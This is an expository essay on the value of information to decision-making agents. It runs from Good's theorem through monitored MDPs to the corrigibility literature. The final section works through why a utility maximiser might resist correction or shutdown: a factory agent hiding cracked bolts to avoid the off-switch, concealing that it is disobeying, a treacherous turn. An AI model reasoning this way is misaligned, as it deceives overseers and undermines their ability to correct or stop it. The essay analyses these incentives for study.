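Good's theorem compares having a signal with having none. In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell compared two signals. He showed that the first is at least as valuable as the second to every expected-utility maximiser, whatever the decision, exactly when someone could produce the second by adding noise to the first, without further information about the world. Statisticians call the noisier signal a garbling of the other. Flipping one in eight of a 90% sensor's readings at random turns it into an 80% sensor, so no maximiser would prefer the 80% sensor if both were free.

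Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of signals unranked. Suppose sensor A flags every bad batch but also 20% of good ones, while sensor B never flags a good batch but misses half of the bad ones. With the payoffs above, A is worth 1.2 and B is worth 1.5. If shipping a bad batch lost 60 instead of 30, A would be worth 4.2 and B only 3. Neither sensor is a garbling of the other, so which one is better depends on how much the agent would lose by shipping a bad batch.

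### The conditions

Good's proof needs all of the following to hold.

- The agent maximises expected utility and has one exact probability for each possibility.
- Looking costs nothing and leaves the options and their payoffs as they were.
- The agent is certain that it will update correctly and then pick the best act.
- The possible signals exclude one another, and the agent can tell which one it has received.
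- The state of the world doesn't depend on what the agent does, and what it does is no evidence about that state.
- Nobody else behaves differently because of what the agent knows.

The condition that information be free excludes any observation that takes money, time or attention. It also excludes tests that spoil what they test. Skyrms takes an example from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by striking it, which uses it up.

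The theorem covers only what an agent learns for itself. Good showed in 1974 that the argument fails when an agent decides whether another agent should learn more before choosing.

### Extra weight on bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility describes agents that care especially about how badly things might go. Such an agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. An ordinary maximiser uses the probability itself as the weight. Squaring the probability, for example, makes the agent cautious.

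A factory agent that squares its probabilities values shipping blind at −30 + 0.9² × 40 = 2.4, so it still prefers shipping to scrapping. Suppose it can have the 70% sensor for free. After a bad reading it would value shipping at about −4.8, so it would scrap the batch. Seen in advance, then, using the sensor means a 3% chance of losing 30, a 34% chance of 0 and a 63% chance of gaining 10. The agent values this at

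−30 + 0.97² × 30 + 0.63² × 10 ≈ 2.2

which is less than 2.4, so it would rather not have the sensor. An ordinary maximiser would be indifferent to it.

The cautious agent's plans conflict with its later choices. Before the reading, it prefers to ship the batch whatever the result, but it knows that it will scrap the batch if the result is bad. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), a paper on whether AI systems would defer to people, explains that such agents give special weight to the risk of misleading evidence, which here is a 27% chance that a good batch will read bad. Wakker (1988) showed that similar refusals of free information arise when an agent violates the independence axiom, the condition about mixing prospects in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

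### Ranges in place of exact probabilities

An agent with little evidence might use a range of probabilities. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes a case in which free information widens such an agent's range, whatever the information turns out to be. The agent's probability that Germany will win the next football World Cup is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Someone also tosses a fair coin. The agent can bet that the two events match, meaning that Germany wins and the coin lands heads, or Germany loses and the coin lands tails. Before the agent sees the coin, the probability of a match is exactly 0.5, however likely Germany is to win.

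If the coin lands heads, a match requires Germany to win, so the probability of a match is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. If it lands tails, a match requires Germany to lose, and the range is the same. Statisticians call this widening dilation.

Suppose the agent must either take the bet, which pays €1 for a match and loses €1 otherwise, or pay €0.50 to get out of it. It chooses the act whose lowest expected value is highest. Before seeing the coin, it takes the bet, which has an expected value of 0. After seeing the coin, the lowest expected value of the bet is 0.1 − 0.9 = −€0.80, so it pays the €0.50. The agent can foresee that it will pay if it looks, whichever way the coin lands, so it prefers not to look.

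### Doubt about one's own updating

Good assumed that the agent updates by conditionalisation, meaning that its new probability for a hypothesis is its old probability for that hypothesis given what it has just learned. His argument also requires the agent to be certain that it will update this way, which is a stronger assumption. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that a rational agent often shouldn't be certain of this. People make well-known mistakes when reasoning about probability, and any physical system, including an AI, can malfunction.

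In Neth's first example, Ann knows that someone will toss a fair coin twice. She can bet on the second toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or decline. If she chooses now, she declines. She could first watch the first toss, which doesn't affect the second. But she gives some probability ε to committing the gambler's fallacy, in which case heads on the first toss would make her 90% sure of tails on the second. She would then take a bet that, by her current estimate, loses $0.50 on average. Watching is therefore worth −ε/2, so she should not watch.

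The information can be relevant and still not be worth having. In a second example the coin has an unknown bias, so heads on the first toss raises the probability of heads on the second to 2/3. Ann can bet $1 at even odds, which would then be worth 1/3 on average, or take a much riskier bet that wins $2 or loses $10, which would be worth −2. If she overreacts to the first toss with probability ε and takes the riskier bet, watching is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε. This is negative once ε is above 1/7. (Neth supposes that overreacting makes her 90% sure, at which point the two bets look equally good to her. She has to be slightly surer than that to prefer the riskier one.)

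Neth also proves that if an agent gives any positive probability to updating incorrectly, there is some decision for which it should refuse free information, provided that its errors don't favour the best acts. The factory agent faces such a decision with the 70% sensor, which is worth nothing to an agent that updates correctly. If the agent gives probability ε to panicking at a bad reading and scrapping the batch, the sensor is worth −0.6ε.

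A slightly unreliable agent can still have reason to learn. Ann, for example, should watch the biased coin if her chance of overreacting is below 1 in 7. Neth suggests that the result explains some ordinary habits, such as marking essays without knowing who wrote them and not checking one's shares every day. In both cases, people may expect to overreact to a small piece of evidence.

### Signals that the agent can't tell apart

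Ahmed and Salow test a different condition with a clock that has a single hand, no markings and 60 possible positions. A viewer who glances at the clock learns the hand's position to within one. If the hand points at 52, the viewer learns only that it points at 51, 52 or 53. The evidence from nearby positions overlaps, and the viewer can't tell exactly which evidence the glance has provided.

A bookmaker offers two bets on the number a hand points at, one on odd and one on even. Each costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Without looking, the viewer thinks each has an even chance and buys neither. If the hand points at 52, a glance leaves three possible positions, two of them odd, so the viewer thinks the bet on odd is two-thirds likely to win and buys it. The bet loses because 52 is even. At every position, a viewer who looks first buys the losing bet and loses 60 cents.

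One could object that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow reply that this is a disputed claim about perception, so a theorem that depends on it is not a platitude. The example also depends on the viewer thinking the three positions equally likely. If the viewer gave a probability of 0.8 to the middle position and 0.1 to each neighbour, they would make the winning bet after a glance and profit by 40 cents.

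### Acts that are evidence about the world

In Newcomb's problem, someone can take an opaque box alone or take it along with a transparent box that holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a psychologist predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An evidential decision theorist judges an act by the outcomes that are likely given that one performs it. If the psychologist's predictions are right 60% of the time, the theorist calculates an expected value of $600,000 for taking only the opaque box and $401,000 for taking both.

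Skyrms adds a free look inside the opaque box and warns that predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. Once the evidential theorist has seen what is in the box, taking both boxes is better by $1,000, whatever the opaque one contains. A person who looks will therefore take both, which is evidence that the opaque box is empty. So the evidential theorist turns down the look, and at 60% accuracy would pay up to $199,000 to avoid it.

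Causal decision theorists count only what an act can bring about. They take both boxes whether or not they look first, so looking does them no harm here. But according to Neth, others have shown that the theorem can fail under both theories when acts and states are not independent.

### Other people's reactions

Wheeler borrows a game from the economist Martin Osborne in which knowing more leaves a player worse off. The world is in one of two equally likely states. The first player can cooperate or play safe, and the second player can make a steady move or take one of two gambles. If the first player cooperates, the steady move earns the second player 2 in either state, while each gamble earns 3 in one state and 0 in the other. If the first player plays safe, all of these payoffs shrink to half or less. The first player earns 1 by playing safe. Cooperating earns the first player 2 if the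 second player makes the steady move and 0 otherwise.

When neither player knows the state, a gamble is worth 1.5 on average and the steady move is worth 2. The second player makes the steady move, the first cooperates, and each gets 2. Now suppose the second player learns the state and the first player knows this. The second player will always pick the gamble that pays off. The first player foresees this and plays safe, which leaves the second player with at most 1.5.

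Learning the state hurts the second player only because the first player knows about it and stops cooperating. A second player who learned the state in secret would get 3, because the first would still cooperate. George Akerlof's analysis of used cars (1970) has the same structure. Buyers who know that the dealer can tell good cars from bad may refuse to buy at all, and the dealer loses sales that a dealer as ignorant as the buyers could have made.

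### Arranging to ignore a signal

Savage supported his version of the theorem by remarking that "the person is free to ignore the observation". An agent with that freedom can always choose the act it would have chosen without looking, which is the second step of the proof. Several of the agents above lack this freedom. The cautious factory agent can't make itself ship after a bad reading, and Ann can't be sure she will ignore the first toss.

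Stuart Armstrong observes in *Agents that don't become maximisers* that an agent able to rewrite itself before the information arrives can regain this freedom. If the information would do harm, the agent turns itself into one that ignores it, so the information can never have negative value. The cautious factory agent could commit to shipping, then let the sensor run, and keep its 2.4.

This remedy works only if the agent acts in time and the rewriting is free and reliable. An agent that doubts its own updating may also doubt its rewriting. In Osborne's game, the first player must see that the second is bound to make the steady move, so a private resolution to make it would achieve nothing.

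Armstrong's example of an agent that may prefer ignorance wants its expected utility to lie between 4 and 6, so it is not a maximiser. It has three options, worth 0, 4 and 11, and chance will remove one before it chooses between the other two. Choosing blindly gives an average of 5, which is within that range. But if the agent waits and finds that the option worth 11 has gone, it can't expect more than 4. It would like to rewrite itself in advance to choose at random. If it can't, it may want to erase its knowledge of what the options are worth, so that its later self will choose at random. The discussion below the post gives a simpler case. An agent that wants its degree of belief in something to stay between 0.4 and 0.6 has a reason not to watch a video that would settle the question.

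### Is it irrational to refuse?

Many decision theorists treat the refusal of free information as a sign of a flaw in the agent's rule for choosing. Wakker took it to show that violating the independence axiom is irrational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein wrote in 2009 that most economists would find such refusals absurd, and Buchak counts them as a serious drawback of her own theory. The complaint is that these agents obstruct themselves. The cautious factory agent would accept a loss to keep its later self uninformed, even though its sensor and reasoning are sound and nobody is working against it.

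Defenders of these theories have two main replies. One is that the theories describe attitudes that many people hold and may be entitled to hold. Neth notes that people who are sensitive to risk and ambiguity might want AI systems acting for them to share those attitudes. Wheeler takes the World Cup case as a reason to narrow Good's principle rather than give up ranges of probability. The other reply is that expected utility theory fails the same test. Ann maximises expected utility with exact probabilities and still turns down free information, so a critic can't fault a rival theory simply for permitting refusals. Neth makes this second reply, but it seems only partly successful. Ann refuses because she might make a mistake later, whereas the cautious factory agent refuses even though it is certain to follow its own rule perfectly.

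Ann's refusal is easier to defend. It would be irrational for her to commit the gambler's fallacy, but she can rationally suspect that she might, especially after watching her friends do so. Neth compares her to Odysseus, who took precautions because he expected the Sirens' song to overcome his judgement. The refusal in Osborne's game involves no error by anyone, now or later. In Newcomb's problem, evidential and causal theorists still disagree about whether turning down the look is a mistake or follows from the right way to value an act.

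## When observing costs more than it is worth

Good's theorem covers free signals, but most signals take time or materials to obtain. An inspector needs time to examine a batch, and the line may have to stop meanwhile. A maximiser obtains a signal only if its value of information exceeds the opportunity cost of the time and materials used, with both measured in utility.

A perfect inspection of the batch is worth 3, as calculated in the previous section, so the agent buys it if it costs 2 and ships without inspecting if it costs 4. The 80% sensor is worth 0.6 and the 90% sensor is worth 1.8, so the agent would pay at most 1.2 to upgrade.

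Under this rule, an observation is an action like any other. The textbook chapter *The Value of Information and Control* gives the example of an agent that has to decide whether to call the fire brigade. It can check for smoke first, which lowers its utility by 20. Checking has no effect on the fire, but the best policy includes it whenever someone reports trouble, because the agent can act on what it finds. The agent could also install a sensor that detects tampering with the alarm. Perfect information about tampering would raise its expected utility from −22.6 to −20.9, so no tampering sensor is worth more than 1.7.

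### When to stop checking

Suppose the factory agent can read the 80% sensor several times on the same batch, with independent errors. One reading is worth 0.6, two are worth 1.56, three 1.75, four 2.21 and five 2.30. The gain from each extra reading doesn't always fall, but the total cannot exceed 3, the value of a perfect inspection, so the gains must shrink towards zero and eventually drop below any fixed price per reading.

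The value added by each reading can rise at first, so an agent that judged each reading by itself might never start. One reading of the 70% sensor is worth nothing, but two are worth 0.66, because two bad readings lower the probability of a good batch to 0.62, low enough for the agent to scrap it.

The agent does better still if it decides after each reading whether to take another. Suppose each reading of the 80% sensor costs 1. No fixed number of readings is worth that cost, but the agent can gain by using a stopping rule. It ships as soon as good readings outnumber bad ones by one, and it scraps as soon as bad ones outnumber good ones by three. This rule yields about 6.39 on average after subtracting the cost of the readings, compared with 6 for shipping without any readings.

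The rule is lopsided because the agent starts out fairly confident that the batch is good. After one good reading it is 97% sure, and a bad reading would only take it back to 90%, where shipping still beats scrapping. When bad readings are three ahead, the probability that the batch is good is down to 12%, and the agent would have to pay for at least three more readings, all of them good, before shipping became the better choice again. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. The agent stops when acting now is worth at least as much as continuing and choosing well later.

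This assumes that the sensor's errors are independent from one reading to the next. If a dirty lens causes them, a second reading only repeats the first and so has no value.

### Rational inattention

Economists have applied the same reasoning to attention. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, review a theory that Christopher Sims proposed in 2003. In its basic form, people can find out anything they like, but taking it in requires effort, so they choose what to learn and how precisely. The agent maximises expected utility minus λ × I, where I is the amount of information it processes and λ is the utility subtracted for each unit.

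The usual measure of I is mutual information, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing, x, from knowing another, y:

I(x; y) = H(x) − average of H(x given y)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty equal to −Σ p log p over the possible values of x. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit. The condition of the factory's batch, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, has 0.47 bits. A perfect inspection removes all of this uncertainty, the 80% sensor removes 0.10 bits on average, and the 70% sensor removes 0.04. A single reading of the 70% sensor never changes the agent's choice, so the agent should ignore it once each bit has a price.

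The theory also predicts that agents will ignore some matters completely. Maćkowiak and colleagues give the case of a manager who sets a price without knowing the state of the market. The best price moves by a for each unit that the market moves, the loss from a wrong price is r times the square of the error, and σ² is the variance of the market as the manager sees it beforehand. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the best level of attention, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, is

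attention = max(0, 1 − λ / (2ra²σ²))

with information measured in natural logarithms. Take r = 1, a = 1 and λ = 2. A market with a variance of 4 gets an attention level of 0.75. If the variance is 1 or less, the manager doesn't look at the market at all. Attention also falls to zero when little is at stake or when the best price hardly depends on the market.

The batch has a similar cut-off. Even if the agent could design the signal that suited it best, it would ship the batch without observing the signal if it had to give up more than about 13.7 units of utility for each bit of information.

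An agent can be wrong about what deserves its attention. In another example from the review, an employer decides whether to hire an applicant. If the employer already expects applicants from a group to be much better or much worse than the alternative, the best policy is to accept or reject them without reading their applications. The theory doesn't require that expectation to be accurate, so an employer with a mistakenly low opinion of a group will also miss the evidence that would correct it.

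Mutual information is a convenient but not always realistic measure of effort. It treats telling 49 balls from 51 as being as easy as telling 10 from 90, provided the agent knows there are only two possibilities, but people find the first task much harder. Maćkowiak and colleagues regard it as a benchmark, and argue that the broad prediction that agents give more attention to what matters more also holds with other measures. They think the theory fits repeated decisions best. It fits badly when only one kind of observation is available, as when a prospector must drill a well to find out whether there is oil.

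### Paying to look or acting blind

An agent running a factory usually has to make many decisions, and because the machines wear, what it learned last week may no longer be true. The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, in which an agent acts step by step, each action earns a reward, and the next state of the world depends only on the current state and the action.

In *Markov decision processes with observation costs*, Reisinger and Tam (2023) charge the agent for observing the state. At each step the agent can either pay to observe the state and choose a new action, or repeat its previous action without observing. If it doesn't observe, it still earns the reward for that step but doesn't find out how much it was.

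Their simplest example is a maintenance problem. A machine has two possible conditions and two settings, and it earns a reward of 1 per step when the setting matches the condition. After each inspection, the agent picks the matching setting. The match survives each further step with probability p, and once lost, it doesn't return until the next inspection. If the agent inspects every m steps, each cycle brings one inspection penalty and an expected reward of 1 + p + p² + … + pᵐ⁻¹. A longer interval means fewer inspections but more time on the wrong setting.

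The table, calculated from Reisinger and Tam's formula, gives the best interval when p is 0.9 and the agent discounts the future by 1% per step.

| Price of an inspection | Best interval |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | every step |
| 0.5 | every 3 steps |
| 1 | every 5 steps |
| 2 | every 8 steps |
| 9.2 or more | never |

An inspection that costs 2, twice what the machine can earn in a step, is still worthwhile because it improves several steps. At 9.2, an inspection costs more than the machine could ever earn from the corrected setting, so the agent doesn't inspect and lets the machine run down.

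A second example shows that observing can be useless to an agent even when it is free. The state is a position on a line, and the reward is highest at zero. The position moves at random but drifts in whichever direction the agent chooses. When the position is far to the right, the agent sets the drift to the left. It then has no reason to observe again until the position could have crossed zero, because no earlier observation would change its choice.

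### When the monitor shows the reward

In other problems the agent can see the state of the world but not always its reward. A monitored Markov decision process, or Mon-MDP, adds a monitor that determines whether the agent sees its reward at each step. The monitor might be a set of sensors or a human supervisor, and using it can carry a penalty. The agent aims to maximise the task's total reward, including rewards it never sees, minus any penalties.

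*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) treats the reward as a fact about the task, whether or not anybody displays it. It describes a supervisor who gives rewards and then leaves. The agent sees no more rewards, but the task hasn't changed, and the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. An agent that maximises the true reward therefore has no reason to slacken when the supervisor leaves, while one that maximises the displayed reward does, because an undisplayed success is worth nothing to it.

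*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates the framework with a corridor that has a small coin near the agent's starting point and a large coin at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has pushed a button that turns the monitor on, and doing so lowers its total reward. The large coin counts toward that total even when the monitor is off, so an agent that cares enough about later rewards does best by walking to the large coin without pushing the button.

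An agent new to the corridor doesn't know which coin is larger, and it can only find out by pushing the button. Many learning algorithms explore through optimism: they assume the best about anything untested and correct the estimate when they see the reward. In the corridor, such an agent assumes that both coins are worth the maximum and walks to the nearer one. It can't see the reward it gets there, so it never corrects its estimate and keeps collecting the small coin forever. It never pushes the button, because it knows about the charge and already expects the maximum from the coins.

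Parisi and colleagues solve this by separating exploration from the pursuit of reward. Their agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and at intervals it heads for the combination it has tried least, regardless of the reward it expects there. It can always see these counts, even when it can't see rewards. As the counts grow, it spends a smaller share of its time exploring.

They tested this in several grid worlds, with a large coin worth 1 and smaller ones worth 0.1. One monitor hid rewards at random. The other four deducted 0.2 from the agent's reward for each use. Depending on the monitor, the agent had to ask to see the reward, push a button, find whichever expert was available, or perform a sequence of actions in the right order. The best policy did not use monitoring in any of these cases. Over 100 runs of each combination, only their method nearly always learned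 the best policy in every setting. The five rival methods did well when rewards were visible and much worse when they were not.

Some rewards may never be visible, for instance in a part of a building without sensors. Under Kazemipour and colleagues' method, the agent assumes the worst about any reward it has not seen and sets aside some episodes purely for trying to see new ones. One of their test worlds has a treasure chest worth 1, gold bars worth 0.1, a snake with a penalty of 10, and some squares with the same penalty that is never visible. Each step with the monitor on subtracts 0.2. The agent learned to switch the monitor off if it started on, then take the shortest path to the chest that avoided both the snake and the squares with hidden penalties. It also learned this, though more slowly, when the monitor showed the reward only 5% of the time while on. The method did better than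 Parisi and colleagues' method on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about as well on the other five.

### Learning to stop asking

An agent in these worlds has to give up reward to observe while it learns, even though the best policy for an agent that already knows the rewards is not to observe. It needs these early observations because they improve every later step. Further observations become less valuable as the agent's estimates become more certain, and they have no value when nothing the monitor might show would change what the agent does.

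Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, watched this happen with a simulated robot that waters plants. The robot gains 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. At each step it can ask to be monitored, which shows it the reward and costs 0.2. Mohammedalamen and Bowling compared three ways of learning:

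- A robot that learned to predict rewards, and used the predictions when it couldn't see the real ones, soon stopped asking and watered the plants well.
- A robot that counted every unseen reward as zero asked all the time. To this robot, watering a dry plant seemed to bring 0.8 with monitoring and nothing without it.
- A robot that learned only from steps with a visible reward asked whenever it watered a plant.

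So a robot can ask for supervision constantly because it is mistaken about what the reward is, and the robot that asked least was the one that had learned the task.

A robot that has learned a task in one place may not do it well in another. In a further experiment, the monitor covered only the left half of the room, and the robot could not request monitoring in the other half. When both halves held the same plants, the robot watered them about equally well. Mohammedalamen and Bowling then put cacti in the unmonitored half, with a penalty of 1 for watering one. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, since it had never seen the penalty. In a room with unfamiliar plants, they trained 500 reward predictors and had the robot plan for the more pessimistic ones. This cut the watering of one unfamiliar kind to about a fifth, without reducing the watering of ordinary plants.

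The decision to stop looking also depends on the rewards staying as they are. In the maintenance problem the agent never finishes looking, because the machine keeps changing. The Mon-MDP experiments keep the reward rule fixed, so an agent that has learned it can safely switch the monitor off. If a supervisor's standards changed from month to month, an agent that had stopped asking would go on meeting the old ones. It would have to estimate how fast they change and ask at intervals, as it does with the machine. (Asking a person also has a price of its own, since it takes up that person's time.)

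### Recounting ten million paperclips

A check with no downside for the agent can lead to the opposite problem. Suppose an agent's only goal is to make exactly 10 million paperclips. It makes and counts them, but it may have miscounted or may misremember the count. Another count would make success slightly more likely, so it counts again.

The forum post *A Little Puzzle about Termination* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom describing this problem for an agent that wants 32 paperclips. He accepted that the benefit of each further test would fall steeply. But as long as no other action had a higher expected utility, the agent would keep testing and acquiring resources for the tests. Waiting for certainty doesn't help, because no finite amount of evidence can raise a probability below 1 to 1.

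Suppose success is worth 1 unit of utility, the first count leaves a 1% chance of an error, and each recount finds and corrects nine-tenths of the errors that remain. The first recount then adds 0.009 to expected utility, the second 0.0009, and so on. If recounting loses no utility and the agent has nothing else to do, it never stops. If each recount loses a millionth of a unit, the agent stops after four. If the loss is a million times smaller still, it stops after ten. Even a tiny loss per recount is therefore enough to make the agent stop, provided that errors become rarer this quickly. The agent's doubts about its own memory might not shrink as fast, and they could call for more elaborate tests.

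One commenter proposed this remedy, a penalty for using resources that would also apply to any helpers the agent set to work. Another suggested making halting as soon as possible part of the agent's goal. The puzzle's author preferred a rule that halts the agent once its probability of success passes a set level. The agent would not need to know that it had reached that level, so it would not have to check its own confidence endlessly. Other commenters objected that an agent able to rewrite itself might remove the rule.

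Another objection was that the agent would soon be unsure mainly about whether these objects were what the user meant by paperclips, and that any reasonably well-designed agent would ask the user. The reply was that the agent would ask and then keep checking, because the user's answer would not make it certain either.

The form of the goal can also limit the recounting. If the paperclips are due by midnight, a later count has no value because it can't lead to a useful correction. If the agent has to make exactly 10 million every year, extravagant checking puts later years at risk. Seizing the world's computers for one more recount might cause an unforeseen accident or provoke people to shut the factory. Either seems more likely than an error that has survived thousands of counts, so the extra certainty about this year would not be worth the risk.

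This argument works much better against huge recounting projects than against small ones that nobody would notice or mind. It also depends on the agent's estimate of the danger. An agent that was sure nobody could stop it would expect less risk from seizing the computers, and it might want them anyway to protect next year's paperclips.

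## The argument that listening to overseers lowers utility

An overseer can do more than supply information at a price. It can stop the agent or change its goal, and a maximiser may count this as a loss even when listening takes no time or materials. The argument has five steps:

1. The agent scores every possible future, including futures in which people have corrected it, by the utility function it has now.
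2. Left to itself, it takes the action with the highest expected utility on that score.
3. Heeding a correction means giving up that action for a different one.
4. So heeding can't raise the agent's expected utility, and lowers it unless the two actions tie.
5. So the agent prefers not to heed, and would give up any amount smaller than the loss to avoid having to.

Several papers developed the argument, which has no standard name. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of almost any design will tend to protect their utility functions from change unless their designers counteract this. Soares and colleagues worked out the consequences for an agent with a shutdown button. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the simplest calculation.

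### An overseer who decides at random

In that game, a robot has an action in mind and three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait for the human to allow or stop it, or switch itself off. The action is worth U and being off is worth 0. Suppose the robot treats the human as an ordinary part of its surroundings, who allows the action with a fixed probability p whatever it is worth. Proposing the action then has an expected utility of

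p × U + (1 − p) × 0 = pU

and the best option without the human is worth max{U, 0}, the larger of U and 0. If U is positive, pU can't exceed U. If U is negative, pU can't exceed 0. Proposing therefore never beats the better of acting and switching off. The incentive to defer, Δ, is pU − max{U, 0}, which is never above zero.

Suppose a production run is worth 1,000 bolts to the factory agent, and the supervisor approves nine runs in ten, whether good or bad. Submitting the run for approval is worth 900, so Δ is −100, and the agent would sacrifice up to 100 bolts to bypass the supervisor. If the run would instead wreck a machine and lose 200 bolts, the agent does best to leave the line idle, since submitting the run is worth −180. Submitting a run lowers the agent's expected utility unless U is zero, or the supervisor is certain to allow a good run or certain to stop a bad one.

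Uncertainty about U alone doesn't change the result. If permission is independent of what the run is worth, submitting is worth p times the average of U, and the same comparison applies. The supervisor's decision then gives the agent no information about U, so to the agent it is equivalent to a random shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built their game to show that the sign of Δ can reverse when the agent is unsure of its goal and treats the human's decision as evidence about it.

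### Corrections that change the goal

Some corrections leave the agent running but replace its goal. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If it accepted an arsonist's suggestion to adopt the goal of burning them, it would work against what it used to value. The agent can foresee this, so it protects its utility function from such changes.

The same reasoning applies when the agent's own programmers propose the change and the change is an improvement. Suppose the factory agent's utility function counts any threaded piece of steel as a bolt, but the programmers meant only bolts that can hold a load. They offer to correct the function. The table gives invented figures for the following month.

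| | Threaded pieces of steel | Bolts that hold a load |
|---|---|---|
| Agent left as it is | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Agent corrected | 70,000 | 70,000 |

The correction gains 50,000 in the right-hand column, which the programmers care about, but loses 30,000 in the left-hand column, the only one that the agent's present utility function covers. The agent may agree with the programmers about every number in the table and about what they had meant to build, and still be willing to give up almost 30,000 pieces of steel to avoid the correction.

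*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains why further thought wouldn't lead an AI to correct its preferences. An AI that keeps making wrong and overconfident predictions has a reason to change how it predicts, because almost any goal is easier to reach with good predictions. But an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall finds, on reflection, that this preference leads to such cheesecakes, so the preference is working well by the AI's own standard.

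Omohundro allows three exceptions, all of which arise because a utility function is physically stored. An agent could have a peculiar function that rewards it for storing a different one. To save space, it could delete parts of a very large function that it never expects to use. Or it could add a desire for revenge and show this to its rivals to deter them, a case Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman. The first two seem unlikely to matter much, but the third shows that a maximiser may accept a new goal when others will treat it better for having one.

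### Paying to avoid the button

Soares and colleagues proved a version of the claim that an agent would accept a loss to avoid correction. Their agent acts once, the programmers then press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, the agent's utility comes from its ordinary task. If they do, shutting down gives it a fixed utility c, and anything else gives it less. The agent will therefore shut down when told to, but its first action depends on c.

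Suppose the agent can run the factory normally, which is worth 1,000 if it continues and carries a 10% chance that the programmers press the button. Or it can spend some effort on hiding cracked bolts from them. This lowers the value of continuing to 980 and the chance of a press to 2%. The two plans are worth

normal running: 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × c = 900 + 0.1c

hiding the cracks: 0.98 × 980 + 0.02 × c = 960.4 + 0.02c

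and hiding is better whenever c is below 755. The theorem states that such a threshold exists for any action that lowers both the value of continuing and the chance of a press. If c is above a different threshold, the agent has the opposite incentive, to get the button pressed, so some designers have tried to make the agent exactly indifferent.

Some of the ways an agent can make its programmers less likely to press the shutdown button are harmless. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that reassures its programmers by taking extra care to ensure that a helper it builds will also accept correction. Better work and better concealment both make a press less likely, and the agent chooses whichever lowers its expected utility less. In the worst case they consider, the agent behaves exactly as its programmers wish until it is powerful enough to resist correction, and then pursues its own goal.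 The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this a "treacherous turn".

### Hearing without having to obey

The loss in expected utility comes from having to obey overseers, so this argument gives a maximiser no reason to avoid hearing them. Under the conditions of Good's theorem, a free signal can't lower a maximiser's expected utility as long as it can still choose how to act afterwards.

The batch of bolts from the earlier sections illustrates the difference. The agent gains 10 by shipping a good batch and loses 30 by shipping a bad one, and it thinks the batch is good with probability 0.9. A supervisor now examines the batch and says "ship" or "scrap". The table shows the agent's expected utility if it ignores the supervisor, if it hears the verdict and then makes its own decision, and if it must obey.

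| Supervisor is right | Ignores | Hears, then decides | Must obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 6 | 6 | 5.4 |
| 80% of the time | 6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 90% of the time | 6 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

With the 70% supervisor, the agent loses 0.6 by having to obey. With the others it loses nothing, since once it has heard "scrap", scrapping is what it would choose anyway. In general, the loss from being bound is

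Σ P(e) × (max EU(a given e) − EU(ordered act given e))

summed over everything the overseer might say. No term can be negative, and the whole sum is zero only if the overseer never orders anything that the agent would rate below its best option after hearing the order.

The claim that heeding an overseer replaces the agent's best action is true only if "best" means best after the agent has considered what the overseer said. Suppose an agent is about to ship, but hears a supervisor who is right 80% of the time say "scrap", and obeys. It has dropped the action it rated highest a moment earlier, and expects to do better as a result. The argument applies to disagreements that remain after the agent has considered what it heard. Disagreement about the goal is the clearest case. If the agent's goal is to maximise a count of threaded steel, the programmers can tell it many true things about load-bearing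 bolts, but these facts won't make their correction score well on that count.

Even hearing an order can lower an agent's utility if the overseer reacts to the agent having heard it. If the overseer punishes only agents that received an order and disobeyed, an agent that intends to carry on regardless does better if the order never arrives. Good's theorem does not cover such cases.

### When heeding still pays

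A maximiser will follow advice about means from anyone who knows more than it does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that knows exactly what a person wants could still choose a disastrous action if it lacked a key fact that the person knows. The pure bolt maximiser is in the same position when its supervisor knows that the steel is faulty. If it believes the supervisor, it will stop the line, because faulty steel means fewer sound bolts.

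Rewards and punishments can also make obedience worthwhile. Suppose stopping the line when told would lose 400 bolts. If the agent carries on, the supervisor notices half the time and cuts the power, which loses 1,000. Disobeying therefore loses 500 bolts on average, so the agent stops. Omohundro suggests that a criminal AI system might even agree to add law-abiding terms to its utility function to avoid confinement. As with the taste for revenge, it would accept a changed goal because of how others would respond.

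This kind of obedience lasts only while the agent has no better way to avoid the penalty. If the agent could use resources worth 50 bolts to hide that the line is running, and this cut the chance of discovery to one in ten, its expected loss from carrying on would be only 50 + 100 = 150 bolts. It would then stop obeying, even though the punishment is as severe as before. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, reach a similar conclusion from a model of an agent that divides its resources among the regions of a small universe. That agent trades and cooperates only while doing so brings it more than taking what it wants by force or other means. Some writers they discuss had hoped that the gains from trade would make powerful AI systems ethical.

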